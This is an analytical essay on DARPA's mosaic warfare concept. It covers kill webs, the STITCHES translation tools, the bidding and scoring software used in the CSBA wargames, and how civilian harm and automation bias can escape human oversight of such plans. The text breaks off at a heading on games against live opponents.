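# Mosaic warfare: how networked sensors and weapons shift military decisions, and what their human overseers may miss

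## What mosaic warfare is and where the idea came from

Mosaic warfare is a US military concept for fighting with many small, specialised units, most of them uncrewed. Software would combine and recombine these units during an operation, while people would set the goals and approve the plans. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, published the idea in 2017. The concept covers how a military might organise, command and buy its forces, and much of it is still a proposal.

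The pilot of a conventional strike-fighter finds a target with the aircraft's own radar, decides to attack, and fires a missile from the same aircraft. Military writers call this self-sufficient fighter a monolithic platform. An enemy who shoots it down removes the sensor, the decision-maker and the weapon together. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) suggests replacing a small formation of these aircraft with one strike-fighter whose pilot directs a group of drones and long-range missiles. Some drones carry sensors and others carry jammers, and a drone could switch from sensing to acting as a decoy or radio relay during a flight. The fighter and its drones form a disaggregated force, meaning one that spreads sensing, deciding and striking over separate units.

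Either way, somebody has to complete a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A DARPA notice to industry, which Breaking Defense's *DARPA's Mosaic Warfare* quoted in 2019, lists the steps as find, fix (pin down where the target is), target, track, engage and assess. The lone fighter's crew handles every step. In the disaggregated force, a different machine may handle each step, and if the enemy destroys one, another can take over. A network with several routes to the same result is called a kill web. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Exploring PRC Research on Kill Chains and Kill Webs* adds the term "kill mesh" for networks that need algorithms to work out the sequence. By that definition, a full mosaic force would be a mesh, though its advocates mostly say "web".

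The name comes from an analogy that Tom Burns, then head of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, liked to use. In *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), he compares today's weapons to jigsaw pieces, each engineered to fit only one place in the picture. Mosaic tiles fit almost anywhere, and the picture survives the loss of a few. The analogy rather hides the hard part, which is connecting the systems. Burns gave the example of a ground robot that spots a tank and sends the coordinates to a launcher out of sight in the rear. He conceded that the Army could not yet do even this, because it had no such vehicles to send forward and its equipment could not exchange that sort of information. Magnuson also mentions reports that the F-22 and the F-35A, the Air Force's two most sophisticated fighters, could not share data without giving up their stealth.

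### The problem: few platforms, costly and easy to predict

Deptula, Penney and colleagues (2019), in *Restoring America's Military Competitiveness*, trace the military problem to American success in the 1991 war against Iraq. US planners treated the Iraqi military as a system and attacked its connections. They bombed one bridge over the Tigris because communication lines from an air defence centre ran underneath it, not to stop Iraqi troops from crossing. Chinese strategists studied that campaign and developed a doctrine for doing the same to the United States by cutting data links, denying commanders contact with their forces and striking the sites through which information flows. Russia's approach is closer to the old Soviet one. It uses long-range anti-aircraft missiles, ballistic missiles and jammers to protect its own forces as they manoeuvre.

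A force built from a few large platforms is an easy target for either approach. According to Clark and colleagues, multi-mission ships and aircraft cost so much that the military can afford only a few, so commanders must protect them by grouping them into big formations such as carrier strike groups. These formations are easy to detect, and an enemy who has watched them for thirty years can guess what each part is for. Taiwan also lies close to China, and the Baltic states close to Russia, so either power might seize its objective before American forces could arrive in strength.

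Mosaic warfare began at least partly as a complaint about procurement, and some of its appeal inside the Pentagon has little to do with any theory of battle. While the United States spent thirty years developing the F-22 fighter, Soviet and then Russian forces fielded six generations of the air defences it would have to face. The Pentagon's 2020 budget included more than $100 billion for buying crewed multi-mission ships and aircraft, about twenty times the amount for developing and buying smaller uncrewed systems. Timothy Grayson, who succeeded Burns in 2018, complained to Weerts (2019), in *Mosaic Warfare*, that even a software-heavy defence programme was lucky to deliver five to ten new capabilities in two to five years.

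Clark and colleagues' proposal is less drastic than the slogans suggest. It would keep most existing ships and aircraft, partly because a destroyer on station reassures allies in a way that a scatter of drones may not. Their plan sets aside a tenth of projected procurement money up to 2035 and spends roughly $100 billion of it on small units, which they judged enough to matter in an operation. DARPA's own contractors disagree about whether the resulting force would be efficient. Clark and colleagues list efficiency among the benefits, because a commander could send just enough force to each task. O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons were less sure after comparing a mosaic force with the human immune system in *Distributed Kill Chains* (2021). They found that such a force might well survive the loss of individual units, but might also be wasteful, since it would rely on an abundance of cheap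 systems, and central commanders could find so many hard to manage.

### Who proposed it, and who paid for the case

DARPA made the idea public in August 2017, around an event in Arlington, Virginia, for about 300 prospective partners. Burns introduced the phrase tentatively, referring to "what might be thought of as 'mosaic warfare'" in DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017). Dan Patt, his deputy, supplied much of the explanation, including the point that the parts should be "attritable", the military's word for cheap enough to lose. Magnuson credits both men with coining the term. After Burns retired in 2018, Grayson became its main public advocate.

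Grayson ran a family of programmes, none of which was called mosaic warfare. Haystead, in *DARPA STO Talks "Architecture on Demand"*, reports that he described them as a "federation of programs", each of which was supposed to be useful on its own. The 2017 announcement had already named six programmes for linking different systems, managing a battle or keeping communications going under attack. The Congressional Research Service (2021) later listed mosaic warfare as DARPA's contribution to joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's wider effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. There is therefore no single mosaic system that anyone could test, buy or cancel, and anyone who claims that mosaic warfare "works" has to say which part they mean.

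Linking weapons from different makers was not new in 2017 either. Late in the Cold War, the Assault Breaker project joined airborne sensors to missiles so that NATO could stop a larger Soviet army without nuclear weapons. Patt called it "very brittle", since each link between two systems took years of engineering. Grayson wanted the people fighting to decide, shortly before a mission, which systems to connect. In the conference speech that Haystead reported, Grayson said his office was trying to break up monolithic architectures as well as monolithic platforms.

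Three studies then developed the idea. Deptula, Penney and their co-authors published the first in September 2019 for the Mitchell Institute, a think tank of the Air Force Association. Clark, Patt and Schramm followed in 2020 with a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), and the RAND Corporation published its study in 2021. None of the three is a disinterested assessment. DARPA paid for all of them, and Breaking Defense points out that the Mitchell Institute exists in part to promote air power. Patt had helped to invent the concept as an official and was running a robotics company when he co-wrote the CSBA report. These interests don't make the studies wrong, and Clark, Patt and Schramm are fairly candid about the limits of their work. They write that the systems mosaic warfare needs "do not yet exist" and that their wargames had to assume engineers would solve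 the main technical problems.

According to CNA (2026), a research organisation that works for the US military, Chinese military writers follow the American discussion of mosaic warfare closely and use US concepts as a benchmark for what China should build. Iran's "mosaic defence" is a separate idea, a 2005 plan that divides the Revolutionary Guards into 31 regional commands so that local forces can keep fighting an invader (Connell, *Iran's Military Doctrine*). To Vima's *Tehran's Mosaic* reproduces a post of 1 March 2026 in which Iran's foreign minister invoked mosaic defence.

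### From network-centric to decision-centric warfare

In the late 1990s, American officers had already promised to transform war by connecting everything, an approach they called network-centric warfare. The Pentagon explained the reasoning to Congress in 2001. According to a summary by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, a robust network lets forces share information, which gives them a common picture of the situation and so helps them coordinate among themselves and act faster.

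Clark and colleagues portray this as a doctrine of central control, in which one commander sees a whole theatre of war and can talk to every unit in it. That seems a little unfair to the theory, since units that coordinate among themselves need less direction from above. The criticism is stronger against the first link, because without a robust network the rest does not follow. It also fits what happened in practice. Deptula and colleagues describe how, in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, plentiful communications let senior commanders manage small actions from far away, which they regard as a mistake. They also report that many people at the time thought this control necessary because bombing that harmed civilians, especially in cities, would lose the support of the population. Some of the central control that mosaic advocates want to remove was therefore there to limit harm to civilians.

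Clark and colleagues propose an alternative called decision-centric warfare, of which mosaic warfare is one version. It makes the opposite assumption about communications, that the enemy will jam them much of the time. Each commander therefore controls whichever forces they can currently reach. Clark and colleagues call this arrangement context-centric C3 (command, control and communications).

The US military has mostly tried to win by attrition, destroying enough of the enemy that it can no longer fight. Decision-centric warfare instead aims to make American decisions faster and the enemy's worse. It draws on the military theorist John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Its proponents argue that sensors are now so common that hiding from observation is nearly impossible, so it is better to target orientation by letting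 the enemy see the drones but not understand what they are for. The two main measures of success are the number of dilemmas a force creates for its opponent and how fast it creates them. A dilemma here is a situation in which every available choice looks bad. Because both measures cover only the opponent, they would not register harm to anyone else, though a commander can still write limits into the orders.

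### Command, control and autonomy

Mosaic warfare separates command from control, which soldiers usually treat as one thing. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), covers both with one phrase about a commander's "authority and direction" over assigned forces. Command means choosing the aims, the limits and the acceptable risk. Control means working out which units should do what, where and when, and then directing them. Under what Clark and colleagues call human command and machine control, people remain in command, but software takes over most of the control and produces plans for the commander to choose from.

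They define autonomy differently from everyday usage, as the delegation of a defined portion of decision-making to a person, a machine or some combination of the two. Autonomy in this sense is a relationship, not a property of a machine. A lieutenant whose captain says "take the bridge, however you like" has it, and so does a drone whose operator lets it choose its own route. Calling a weapon "autonomous" therefore tells you very little unless you know who delegated which decision to it.

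Two standard terms describe human control over the use of force. A person *in the loop* must approve each strike before it happens, while a person *on the loop* supervises and can stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead. Mosaic warfare doesn't fit either term neatly. The commander in the CSBA report approves a course of action, meaning a whole plan, and one plan may contain many strikes by units that have since lost contact, so it is not clear that anyone has looked at each target.

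DARPA's planners saw part of this difficulty early. O'Donoughue and colleagues reproduce a chart, adapted from a 2018 briefing by Grayson, of four stages on the way to mosaic warfare, in which a force spreads its sensing and firing over many machines. The chart lists a single challenge for the last stage: "Scale limited by human decisionmakers". A military could respond by training more commanders or by asking each of them to decide less, and the software exists largely to make the second option possible. The ethicist S. Kate Devitt has raised the concern that this may lead the network and its overseers to register only military objectives and miss the effects on people and culture.

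## How separate sensors and weapons are joined into a kill web

A warship usually carries the radar, crew and interceptor it needs to stop a cruise missile. Clark and colleagues describe four stages from this arrangement to a full mosaic force, with the parts connected a little more loosely at each step.

### Four stages from one platform to a mosaic

In the first stage, the ship completes the kill chain on its own, so an enemy who jams its radio does not stop it from shooting. But it can only shoot at what its own radar detects, and the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close.

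The second stage is a fixed "system of systems", in which engineers link specific systems in advance. If they link the ship to a radar aircraft, for example, it can fire at a missile beyond its own horizon. But the ship then depends on the aircraft and on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and the link joins only the systems it was built for. Clark and colleagues think China's military relies on fixed arrangements of this sort, and that a more adaptable force could beat it.

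The third stage is the kill web. Many ships, aircraft and launchers can exchange data, and planners choose among the possible combinations before a mission. If they expect the enemy to jam one type of radar, they can choose a combination that doesn't rely on it. The units must now be able to process each other's data, and the planners must have guessed right, because their choice is fixed once the mission begins.

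In a full mosaic, the fourth stage, units change partners and roles during the mission. If the enemy shoots down the radar aircraft, a drone acting as a decoy might take over the sensing while a different ship fires. This requires communications that work during the fight and a way to find new combinations faster than a human staff can. Clark and colleagues assign the search for combinations to software.

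DARPA's own version of the path, which O'Donoughue and colleagues reproduce from the 2018 briefing, divides the stages slightly differently. It lists a real project as an example for each of the two earlier stages, but the examples for the adaptive kill web and mosaic warfare are listed only as "TBD" (to be determined).

### Counting the combinations

Clark and colleagues wanted a measure of how hard a force would be for an enemy to understand. They count the ways in which a group of units can combine a sensor, a control node (the element that directs the strike) and a weapon or jammer. The natural logarithm of that count is the force's complexity score. If every unit can work with every other, the formula is:

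score = ln(sensors × control nodes × weapons)

The forces in this table are invented, to show how the score behaves.

| Force | Possible chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-contained aircraft | 2 | 0.69 |
| Four sensors, three control nodes, five weapons | 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 | 4.09 |
| The same force after losing one sensor | 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 | 3.81 |
| The same force after losing one control node | 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 | 3.69 |
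| The original force plus one unit of each kind | 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 | 4.79 |

The force still has 45 chains after losing a quarter of its sensors, and this resilience is the main attraction of a web. The pair of aircraft would drop from two chains to one, and its score would fall from 0.69 to zero.

The comparison overstates the web's advantage, though, because it sets twelve units against two. Twelve self-contained aircraft would have twelve chains and a score of 2.48. The score also leaves out cost, so it doesn't show whether a military could buy the twelve smaller units for the price of two aircraft. The web's sixty chains all pass through three control nodes, so if each node can direct one strike at a time, the force can carry out only three strikes at once. An enemy could break all sixty chains by destroying or jamming those three nodes.

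In the last of Clark and colleagues' three wargames, at least three quarters of the mosaic force's groupings scored higher than three quarters of the traditional force's. That result follows almost directly from how the two forces were designed. It would mean more if the extra combinations had confused an opposing team, but no live team played the enemy, and the organisers had scripted most of its moves. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their games did not settle whether complexity makes an opponent's decisions worse.

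Complexity also makes the force harder for its own side to oversee. A person reviewing every possible chain in the example would have 60 to check, and three more machines would double that to 120, which would take two hours at a minute each. In practice, software would narrow the choice to a few plans. But the chains may differ in ways that matter to people near the target, even though the score gives them the same weight. One might pair a sharp camera with a small warhead, and another a coarse radar with a large one.

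### What the Navy built

The most useful real case is Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air, or NIFC-CA, a US Navy project for shooting down cruise missiles and aircraft beyond a ship's horizon. O'Donoughue and colleagues chose it because it resembled a mosaic force, had produced enough data to study, and already partly worked. An E-2D radar aircraft detects the incoming missile and sends its track to a ship over a data network. The ship's Aegis combat system then launches an SM-6 interceptor at the missile, which the ship's own radar may never have detected. The Navy also planned one chain for fighter aircraft and another for forces on land.

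The Navy set up the project in 2002 and fielded its first version with a carrier group in March 2015. That took about thirteen years, whereas mosaic warfare is meant to allow forces to be assembled during a battle. Some of the delay came from waiting for aircraft and other components still in development, and some from joining older systems not designed to work together. O'Donoughue and colleagues expect later versions to take less time.

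NIFC-CA also survived the loss of a planned component, a radar on a tethered balloon called JLENS. In 2015 one of the balloons broke loose and dragged its cable across Maryland and Pennsylvania, and the Army suspended the programme. NIFC-CA continued because the E-2D could do much the same job. This is decent evidence for redundancy, although the loss came from an accident and a budget cut rather than an enemy attack, and redundancy helps only where a substitute exists. O'Donoughue and colleagues add that cancelling the interceptor or the data network would have done far more damage and might have ended the project.

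Data sent from one machine to another must arrive promptly and with the correct time attached. An interceptor has to hit another missile while both travel at hundreds of miles an hour. O'Donoughue and colleagues describe how, in the 1991 Gulf War, a software fault put a Patriot air defence system's timing off by 0.3433 seconds. An Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran.

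The Navy could test for such faults because it had defined its few chains in advance. A mosaic force would have many more, including some that use equipment nobody has built yet. O'Donoughue and colleagues call testing such systems, and the AI in them, "a monumental task". They suggest that testers might have to accept some chance of unexpected behaviour and try to limit the risk. That is uncomfortable in a network that fires missiles. The NIFC-CA project offers little reassurance, because it showed that separate machines can complete a chain but did not test rearranging them during a fight.

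### Translating between systems

The Navy made its systems compatible partly by settling on a common data format early, which is harder to do across a whole military. *Global interoperability without global consensus, a DARPA solution via the STITCHES toolchain* (Jones, 2019) explains that armed forces keep upgrading their equipment against new threats, so it repeatedly stops matching any common standard. Even two versions of the same standard may need custom programming before they can exchange messages. DARPA's alternative, STITCHES, is a set of software tools that translates between systems' formats without changing them.

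*STITCHES* (Fortunato, 2016) describes a way to translate between formats with fewer translators. Engineers connect each new format to one already in the collection, and the software reaches all the others by chaining translations. Five formats then need four two-way links, and a sixth adds one. Writing a separate translator for every pair would take ten two-way translators for five formats and five more for a sixth.

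Fortunato's example uses a sensor, a tracker and a display whose clocks disagree. Engineers write one rule that converts sensor time to tracker time by subtracting 17, another that converts sensor time to display time by subtracting 36, and the reverse of each. Nobody writes a rule from tracker to display, so the STITCHES software finds a path through the sensor's format. It adds 17 to tracker time to get sensor time, then subtracts 36 to get display time, a net subtraction of 19. After finding such paths for all the parts of a message, STITCHES generates a small program that sits between the two systems and converts their messages.

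Fortunato reports that preparing a system for STITCHES takes days and building a new combination takes hours. Jones says a whole combination takes minutes to hours, compared with months to years by the usual methods. In Fortunato's tests, converting every field in a message took one to two milliseconds, but the tests ran on a single workstation, with no radio link and the security checks switched off.

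People still have to agree on what the data mean. Each link needs engineers who understand the formats at both ends, and a mistake in one link would spread to every path that uses it. Translation cannot add information that the original message lacks. If no system in a network has a field for civilians near a target, STITCHES will not create one. Translation may also lose information. In Fortunato's example, the sensor's message includes the sensor's probability of detecting an object, but the display's message has no place for that figure, so the person watching the screen would not see how reliable the sensor is.

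The STITCHES software has worked outside the laboratory. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an Air Force demonstration that year with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. After a separate program recommended which units to use, STITCHES carried the messages between machines that sent up fighters and intercepted cruise missiles. None of the equipment needed a hardware upgrade. But FedScoop reported Grayson's complaint that the military had no unit structure for using the software effectively. The Air Force has since fielded STITCHES, according to Defense Daily.

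### What can go wrong in a large network

O'Donoughue and colleagues turned to biology for a model of a network with far more parts than the Navy's. They looked at flocks of birds, shoals of fish and swarms of bees, but these groups lack the specialists found in the human immune system. Some immune cells attack almost any invader within hours, while each T cell recognises one target and needs days to multiply into useful numbers. The cells coordinate through chemical signals, and some remain afterwards to speed up the response if the same infection returns.

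O'Donoughue and colleagues conclude that a force survives by having different ways to do a job, which spare copies of one machine do not provide. If an enemy learns to defeat radar-guided missiles, a force that owns only those is in trouble however many it has. A few heat-seeking missiles would help more than extra radar-guided ones. The count of chains in the invented example does not reflect this, because five identical missiles are counted as five separate options.

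The immune system's failures also suggest how a military network could fail. In a cytokine storm, too many immune cells gather in one place and damage the surrounding tissue. A military network might do something similar if it overestimated a threat or if an enemy planted false messages. In autoimmune disease, cells attack the body they belong to, which O'Donoughue and colleagues compare to a network that misidentifies a whole class of friendly aircraft as hostile. HIV destroys the cells that should fight infection, much as an enemy might attack the network itself. O'Donoughue and colleagues also describe allergy, a reaction to something harmless, but they don't give the obvious military example, which would be an attack on civilians.

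The analogy is fairly weak evidence. Evolution can show that an arrangement was useful at some point, but not that it was the best one available. O'Donoughue and colleagues also point out that the immune system is defending, with superior numbers nearby and a bloodstream to move them. An American force near Taiwan would have to bring its units from far away, station them there beforehand or manufacture them close to the battle.

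### Jamming, fuel and supplies

A single aircraft can link its sensors and weapons by wire, but a kill web links them by radio, which an enemy can jam. Clark and colleagues answer that a unit needs to reach only a neighbour, which can relay the message, and that a network with several kinds of radio can route around a jammed one. During an outage, each unit would use its own sensors and software models to predict what the others are doing. This would help, but a prediction can be wrong, and a unit that has lost contact may not be told that the situation has changed. The wargames run by Clark and colleagues included jamming but assumed that the units could otherwise exchange data through STITCHES or relay aircraft.

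Small machines carry little fuel. Larger drones can stay out longer, but they have no crew to repair them and may lack backup systems. Clark and colleagues would compensate by using many units, treating some as expendable and finding ways to recover or resupply others automatically. The small machines also need transport to the battle. In the wargames, traditional ships and aircraft carried them forward unless planners had placed them nearby in advance, so a mosaic force still depends on the large platforms whose vulnerability was the reason for building it.

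Supplying scattered units that keep changing groups is harder still. Clark and colleagues suggest foraging, 3D printing, supplies placed in advance and software that predicts what each unit will need, but say the subject needs more research. Their wargames did not test these ideas. The scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, and the small units were treated as expendable once deployed.

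Clark and colleagues write that security and counter-insurgency operations "may be better suited" to traditional crewed units than to such forces, because this work calls for predictable behaviour and frequent use of human operators. They make an exception for tasks such as guarding a base against terrorists, where wide coverage and uncertainty help the defender. The advice is sensible, but it sorts operations by type, and civilians are present in other kinds of operation too. American planners most want a faster force for Taiwan and the Baltic states, which are full of towns and cities.

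## How control software turns an order into a plan

Suppose an enemy has put an air defence radar on a hill above a port town, and an American commander wants it out of action before dawn. A ship with long-range missiles is some distance away. Several small armed drones are closer, along with others that can jam radars or act as decoys. The example is invented, but Clark and colleagues describe their control software in enough detail to show how it would turn a typed order like this into a plan.

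### From the order to a choice of plans

The commander first types in the task. In the wargames that tested the design, an order gave the task, its context, place, time and priority, and how much risk the commander would accept. This order might read "disable the radar by 04:00, high priority, loss of drones acceptable." The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness, on which much of the later calculation depends.

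The software then works out which units the commander can reach by radio, and keeps the number small enough for one person to manage. If jamming has cut off the ship, another commander may take control of it. The commander chooses which of the reachable units to make available. Holding the ship back to defend the harbour, for example, would rule out every plan that uses its missiles.

The software then collects a bid from each available unit. The bid lists details that affect what the unit could contribute, such as its distance from the target, its equipment and its condition. A drone ten minutes away makes a better bid than a similar drone an hour away. The software uses these bids to assign units to tasks in order of priority, so less important tasks get whichever units are left.

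Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing service, which sends the driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. The comparison fits the mechanics, but a taxi ride mostly concerns the driver and the passenger. A strike on this hill also affects the people who live below it, and no one represents them in the bidding.

The software assembles complete courses of action using models of how different combinations would perform. Each sets out the units, tactics and movements for every task in the order. In the wargames, the commander received three such plans, each with a score called a figure of merit. For the radar, plan A might use a large missile from the ship, and plan B a group of drones with small warheads.

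The commander checks the plans against the overall strategy and guidance from superiors, then picks one or changes the order and runs the software again. Clark and colleagues concede that reruns use up some of the time the software is meant to save. Human staff then send out the orders for the chosen plan, though the software might later take over that job. Units report back when they finish, when they find they cannot finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about. Clark and colleagues give the example of an unexpected enemy force. A commander could presumably also ask to hear about civilians near the radar, but would get that report only if a sensor could recognise them and the radio still worked.

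Commanders in the wargames who disliked all three plans had to change the order and rerun the software, because they could not write their own plan. Clark and colleagues wanted to stop players from falling back on habitual tactics that an enemy would expect, which is a reasonable aim for an experiment about unfamiliar tactics.

The rule still left commanders considerable control, since they could withdraw a unit, change a priority or drop the task. But it made some knowledge hard to use. A commander who knew that dock workers slept in a shed beside the radar would have had to try different settings until one happened to produce a plan that spared the shed. For a real system, Clark and colleagues expect commanders to scrutinise recommendations and revise plans at first, then accept the recommendations more readily as the software builds up a track record.

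### Searching for a good plan

According to Clark and colleagues, the software could "exhaustively assess" the possible combinations of units and tactics, which a human staff cannot do. But software can do this only for small problems. If each of twenty units can go to any of ten tasks, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

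The paper *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that matching weapons to targets is an NP-complete problem, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Practical programs therefore search for a good answer in the time available, rather than the best one.

The wargame designers ran into the same difficulty. Schramm, Clark and Patt's *Mosaic wargame series* (OR/MS Today, 2019), written while the games were still under way, describes how they began with a formal optimisation problem and quickly abandoned it. They replaced it with a program called the Controller, which rated each unit by how much its presence would serve the commander's stated preferences. The Controller was a heuristic, a shortcut that finds a workable answer without guaranteeing the best one, and they acknowledge that it was "not a true AI".

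The "bids" in the games were therefore ratings that a program calculated from a list of forces. The designers also made sure the Controller always returned a feasible plan. That kept the games moving, but a commander with a bad idea would still receive options for carrying it out.

A real version would need better forecasts. A detailed simulation may take minutes to run when the commander has only seconds, so Clark and colleagues suggest using machine learning to compare a proposed plan with past operations. Data would be plentiful for some tasks but scarce for others, such as jamming an enemy radar that American forces have faced only in simulations. They acknowledge that people cannot easily trace a machine-learning forecast back to the data behind it, and propose that the software show the reasoning behind its output, for instance with a diagram of how the units would move and what communications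 they would need.

In their 2021 follow-up study, *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Walton point out that an enemy could mislead software that learns without supervision. The enemy might stage feints and let certain attacks appear to succeed, so that the software learns to recommend plans that would otherwise fail. They also argue against always choosing the plan with the best chance of success, because that commits units early and leaves the commander fewer options later.

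DARPA has tried to build a market for military units through its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) programme. According to DARPA's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs*, the programme adapts e-commerce software so that "consumers" who need a task done can find "suppliers" of sensors, weapons and support. In a talk covered by C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020), Grayson said the aim was to find a "good enough" capability. ACK's manager told DARPA that the software analysed thousands of options before recommending units in the Air Force's 2020 demonstration.

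A market also needs prices, and these are hard to set. A fighter squadron has its own missions, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against another unit's request to disable a radar. ACK may also make oversight harder, because suppliers can offer an effect without revealing how they would achieve it. This protects secret equipment, but a commander who accepts an offer to "disable the radar by 04:00" without knowing whether it involves jamming or explosives may be unable to judge what it would do to the town.

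### What the figure of merit counts

In the wargames, each plan had a figure of merit that combined its effectiveness against the enemy with how well it met the criteria in the order. Clark and colleagues warn that this figure did not truly measure what the force could do. Players still relied on it when choosing among the three plans.

The effectiveness part came from Lanchester's model, a mathematical description of two sides shooting at each other. In the best-known version, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting:

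dB/dt = −r × R

dR/dt = −b × B

B and R are the numbers of American (blue) and enemy (red) units, and b and r are the effectiveness of a single unit on each side. If all units are equally effective, ten blue units that fight eight red ones to the finish will have √(10² − 8²) = 6 left.

The Controller used the players' estimate of the enemy's strength, and only the umpires knew the true figure. If red really had twelve units, it would win with six or seven left, even though the commander had seen a forecast of comfortable victory. The equations also cover only the two sides fighting, so the number of people living in the port town would not change the forecast for the radar strike.

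Players could adjust the importance of each task, the estimate of the enemy, the preference for crewed or uncrewed units, and the amount of surveillance. More surveillance might help someone notice civilians, but civilian harm does not appear in the published descriptions of the score and its settings. This omission is understandable in a game meant to test whether the basic idea could work, but it would be a serious gap in software that planned real strikes.

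An invented score for the radar example shows how the gap could change a decision:

score = 0.7 × success + 0.3 × fit

Success is the forecast chance of disabling the radar, and fit is how closely the plan matches the order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plan A, the large missile, has 0.90 for success and 0.80 for fit. Plan B, the drones, has 0.80 for success and 0.85 for fit. A more careful version of the score subtracts 0.02 for each civilian the strike is expected to kill or injure. Planners expect six such casualties under plan A and one under plan B.

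| How the software scores the plans | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm left out | 0.63 + 0.24 = 0.870 | 0.56 + 0.255 = 0.815 | A |
| 0.02 off per expected casualty | 0.870 − 0.120 = 0.750 | 0.815 − 0.020 = 0.795 | B |
| Same deduction, but the data omit plan A's six civilians | 0.870 | 0.795 | A |

In the last row, the formula deducts points for civilian casualties, but plan A wins by 0.075, a wider margin than the 0.055 it had when the score ignored civilians altogether. The score still penalises plan B for the one person in the data but does not penalise plan A for the six people missing from it. A partial record can therefore steer strikes towards places nobody has looked at properly. Anyone who inspected the formula might miss this and be reassured by the deduction for civilian casualties.

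Somebody also has to decide how large the deduction should be. The two plans tie at 0.011 per casualty. At 0.01, plan A scores 0.810 and plan B 0.805, and a commander who saw only those totals could not tell that plan A would cause five more casualties. Choosing between 0.01 and 0.02 means judging how much military advantage is worth a civilian's life, even though it looks like a technical setting, and a programmer may have made that choice long before the battle.

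A commander could instead set a limit on civilian harm. If the order ruled out any plan with more than three expected casualties, the software would discard plan A, even if its chance of success were high enough to outweigh a deduction for casualties. But the limit alone would not favor a plan with no expected casualties over one with three, so a planner might want to use a deduction as well. Neither method would count the six people missing from the data.

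The CSBA design could include limits of this sort, because commanders can already attach constraints to their orders. The published score is therefore weak evidence that a mosaic force would ignore civilians, but it suggests that somebody would have to add such limits deliberately.

Research on assigning weapons to targets has a similar gap. *Distributed Marginal Return* reports that earlier researchers tried to maximise the destruction of targets or the overall probability of damage, protect their own side's assets, or save money. The paper also argues that better assignment minimises collateral damage by making operations more precise. This may well happen when a program picks a smaller weapon because it suits the target, but the benefit would be a by-product of the other aims. In the radar example, the larger missile is the better choice unless the calculation includes civilians.

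### The three CSBA wargames

Clark and colleagues set their three wargames in about 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped the government resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, a regional power attacked American allies, and the episodes included a hostage rescue and a search for nuclear material. In the third and hardest, the players attacked a network of enemy radars, missiles and aircraft in Tanzania and Kenya.

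A traditional team used a force based on the Pentagon's existing plans and did its own planning. On the mosaic side, a command cell set the strategy and divided the work among three planning cells, each of which had a third of the mosaic units and used the Controller. The two forces were about equal in overall capability, and each played against the same scripted enemy rather than against the other. Umpires worked out the results with a model that had no random element, so they could later replay a turn and see what a different decision would have done.

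The mosaic cells planned faster than the traditional team, and their planning times varied less. They described the Controller's proposals as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them, while the traditional team had to build each plan from scratch.

The mosaic side also carried out more actions at once, although the gap narrowed in the third game. By then, returning players on the traditional team were assuming that their subordinates would work out the details, as is ordinary military practice under mission command. This worked until losses mounted and the team had to think harder about tactics. The team spent so long planning the fifth turn that no time remained for the sixth.

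In the third game, only the mosaic team achieved its objectives, and it did so after two of the three phases. It began with many risky attacks across the region, then concentrated on the main missile sites, and finally spread out again to stop the enemy from recovering. It lost more units than the traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much. The traditional team tried the same kind of broad attack, lost ships and aircraft it could not spare, and had to take on one operation at a time.

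The mosaic side clearly won, but it is hard to say why. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that it had more people, who could consider more tasks at once, although the smaller team may have found it easier to agree. Only the mosaic side had planning software, and Clark and colleagues accept that a modelling tool might have helped the traditional team too. A better experiment would have tested each type of force with and without the software. Some of the advantage credited to small, flexible units may have come from the Controller.

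The scoring may have favoured the mosaic side too. OR/MS Today reports that the Controller and the umpires' model used the same basic ideas, although the umpires had accurate information about the enemy. The mosaic players therefore chose among plans that a program had selected by a standard close to the umpires', while the traditional team had no such guidance. Both sides' results also depend on the designers' assumption that the underlying technology would work.

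The published results cover the complexity of the forces, planning speed, simultaneous actions, losses and military success. They do not include civilian casualties, even for the game that began with an evacuation of civilians, so they don't show whether the faster side would have harmed more civilians or fewer.

### Why the players accepted the plans

The players accepted the Controller's recommendations so readily that it surprised the designers, who had made plans in case the players revolted against the arrangement. Some players even credited the Controller with features it did not have.

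Clark and colleagues report that players tended to accept the proposed units and tactics "without significant question or analysis". They attribute this to the game's simplicity. The Controller could not simulate operations as a real system would, and it used extremely simplified descriptions of the mosaic units, so players had little to examine.

Time pressure was probably another reason players approved plans quickly. The umpires made a force less effective if its commanders took a long time to choose a plan. In some cases, according to OR/MS Today, the penalty reached 40 percent, and a few forces that were larger and better than the enemy's lost because of it. The penalty had some basis, since delay also hurts a force in a real battle, but it meant that players risked weakening their force if they spent time questioning a plan. Their quick approval is therefore poor evidence that they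 trusted the software, and trust was one of the things the wargames were supposed to test.

Players often doubted plans that combined units in unfamiliar ways, and they asked what communications a plan would need, how the units would move and why each unit mattered. The Controller could not give them this detail. All the requests that Clark and colleagues list are about whether the plan would work, not what else was near the target. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a better guide to how real supervisors might behave.

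### Games against live opponents

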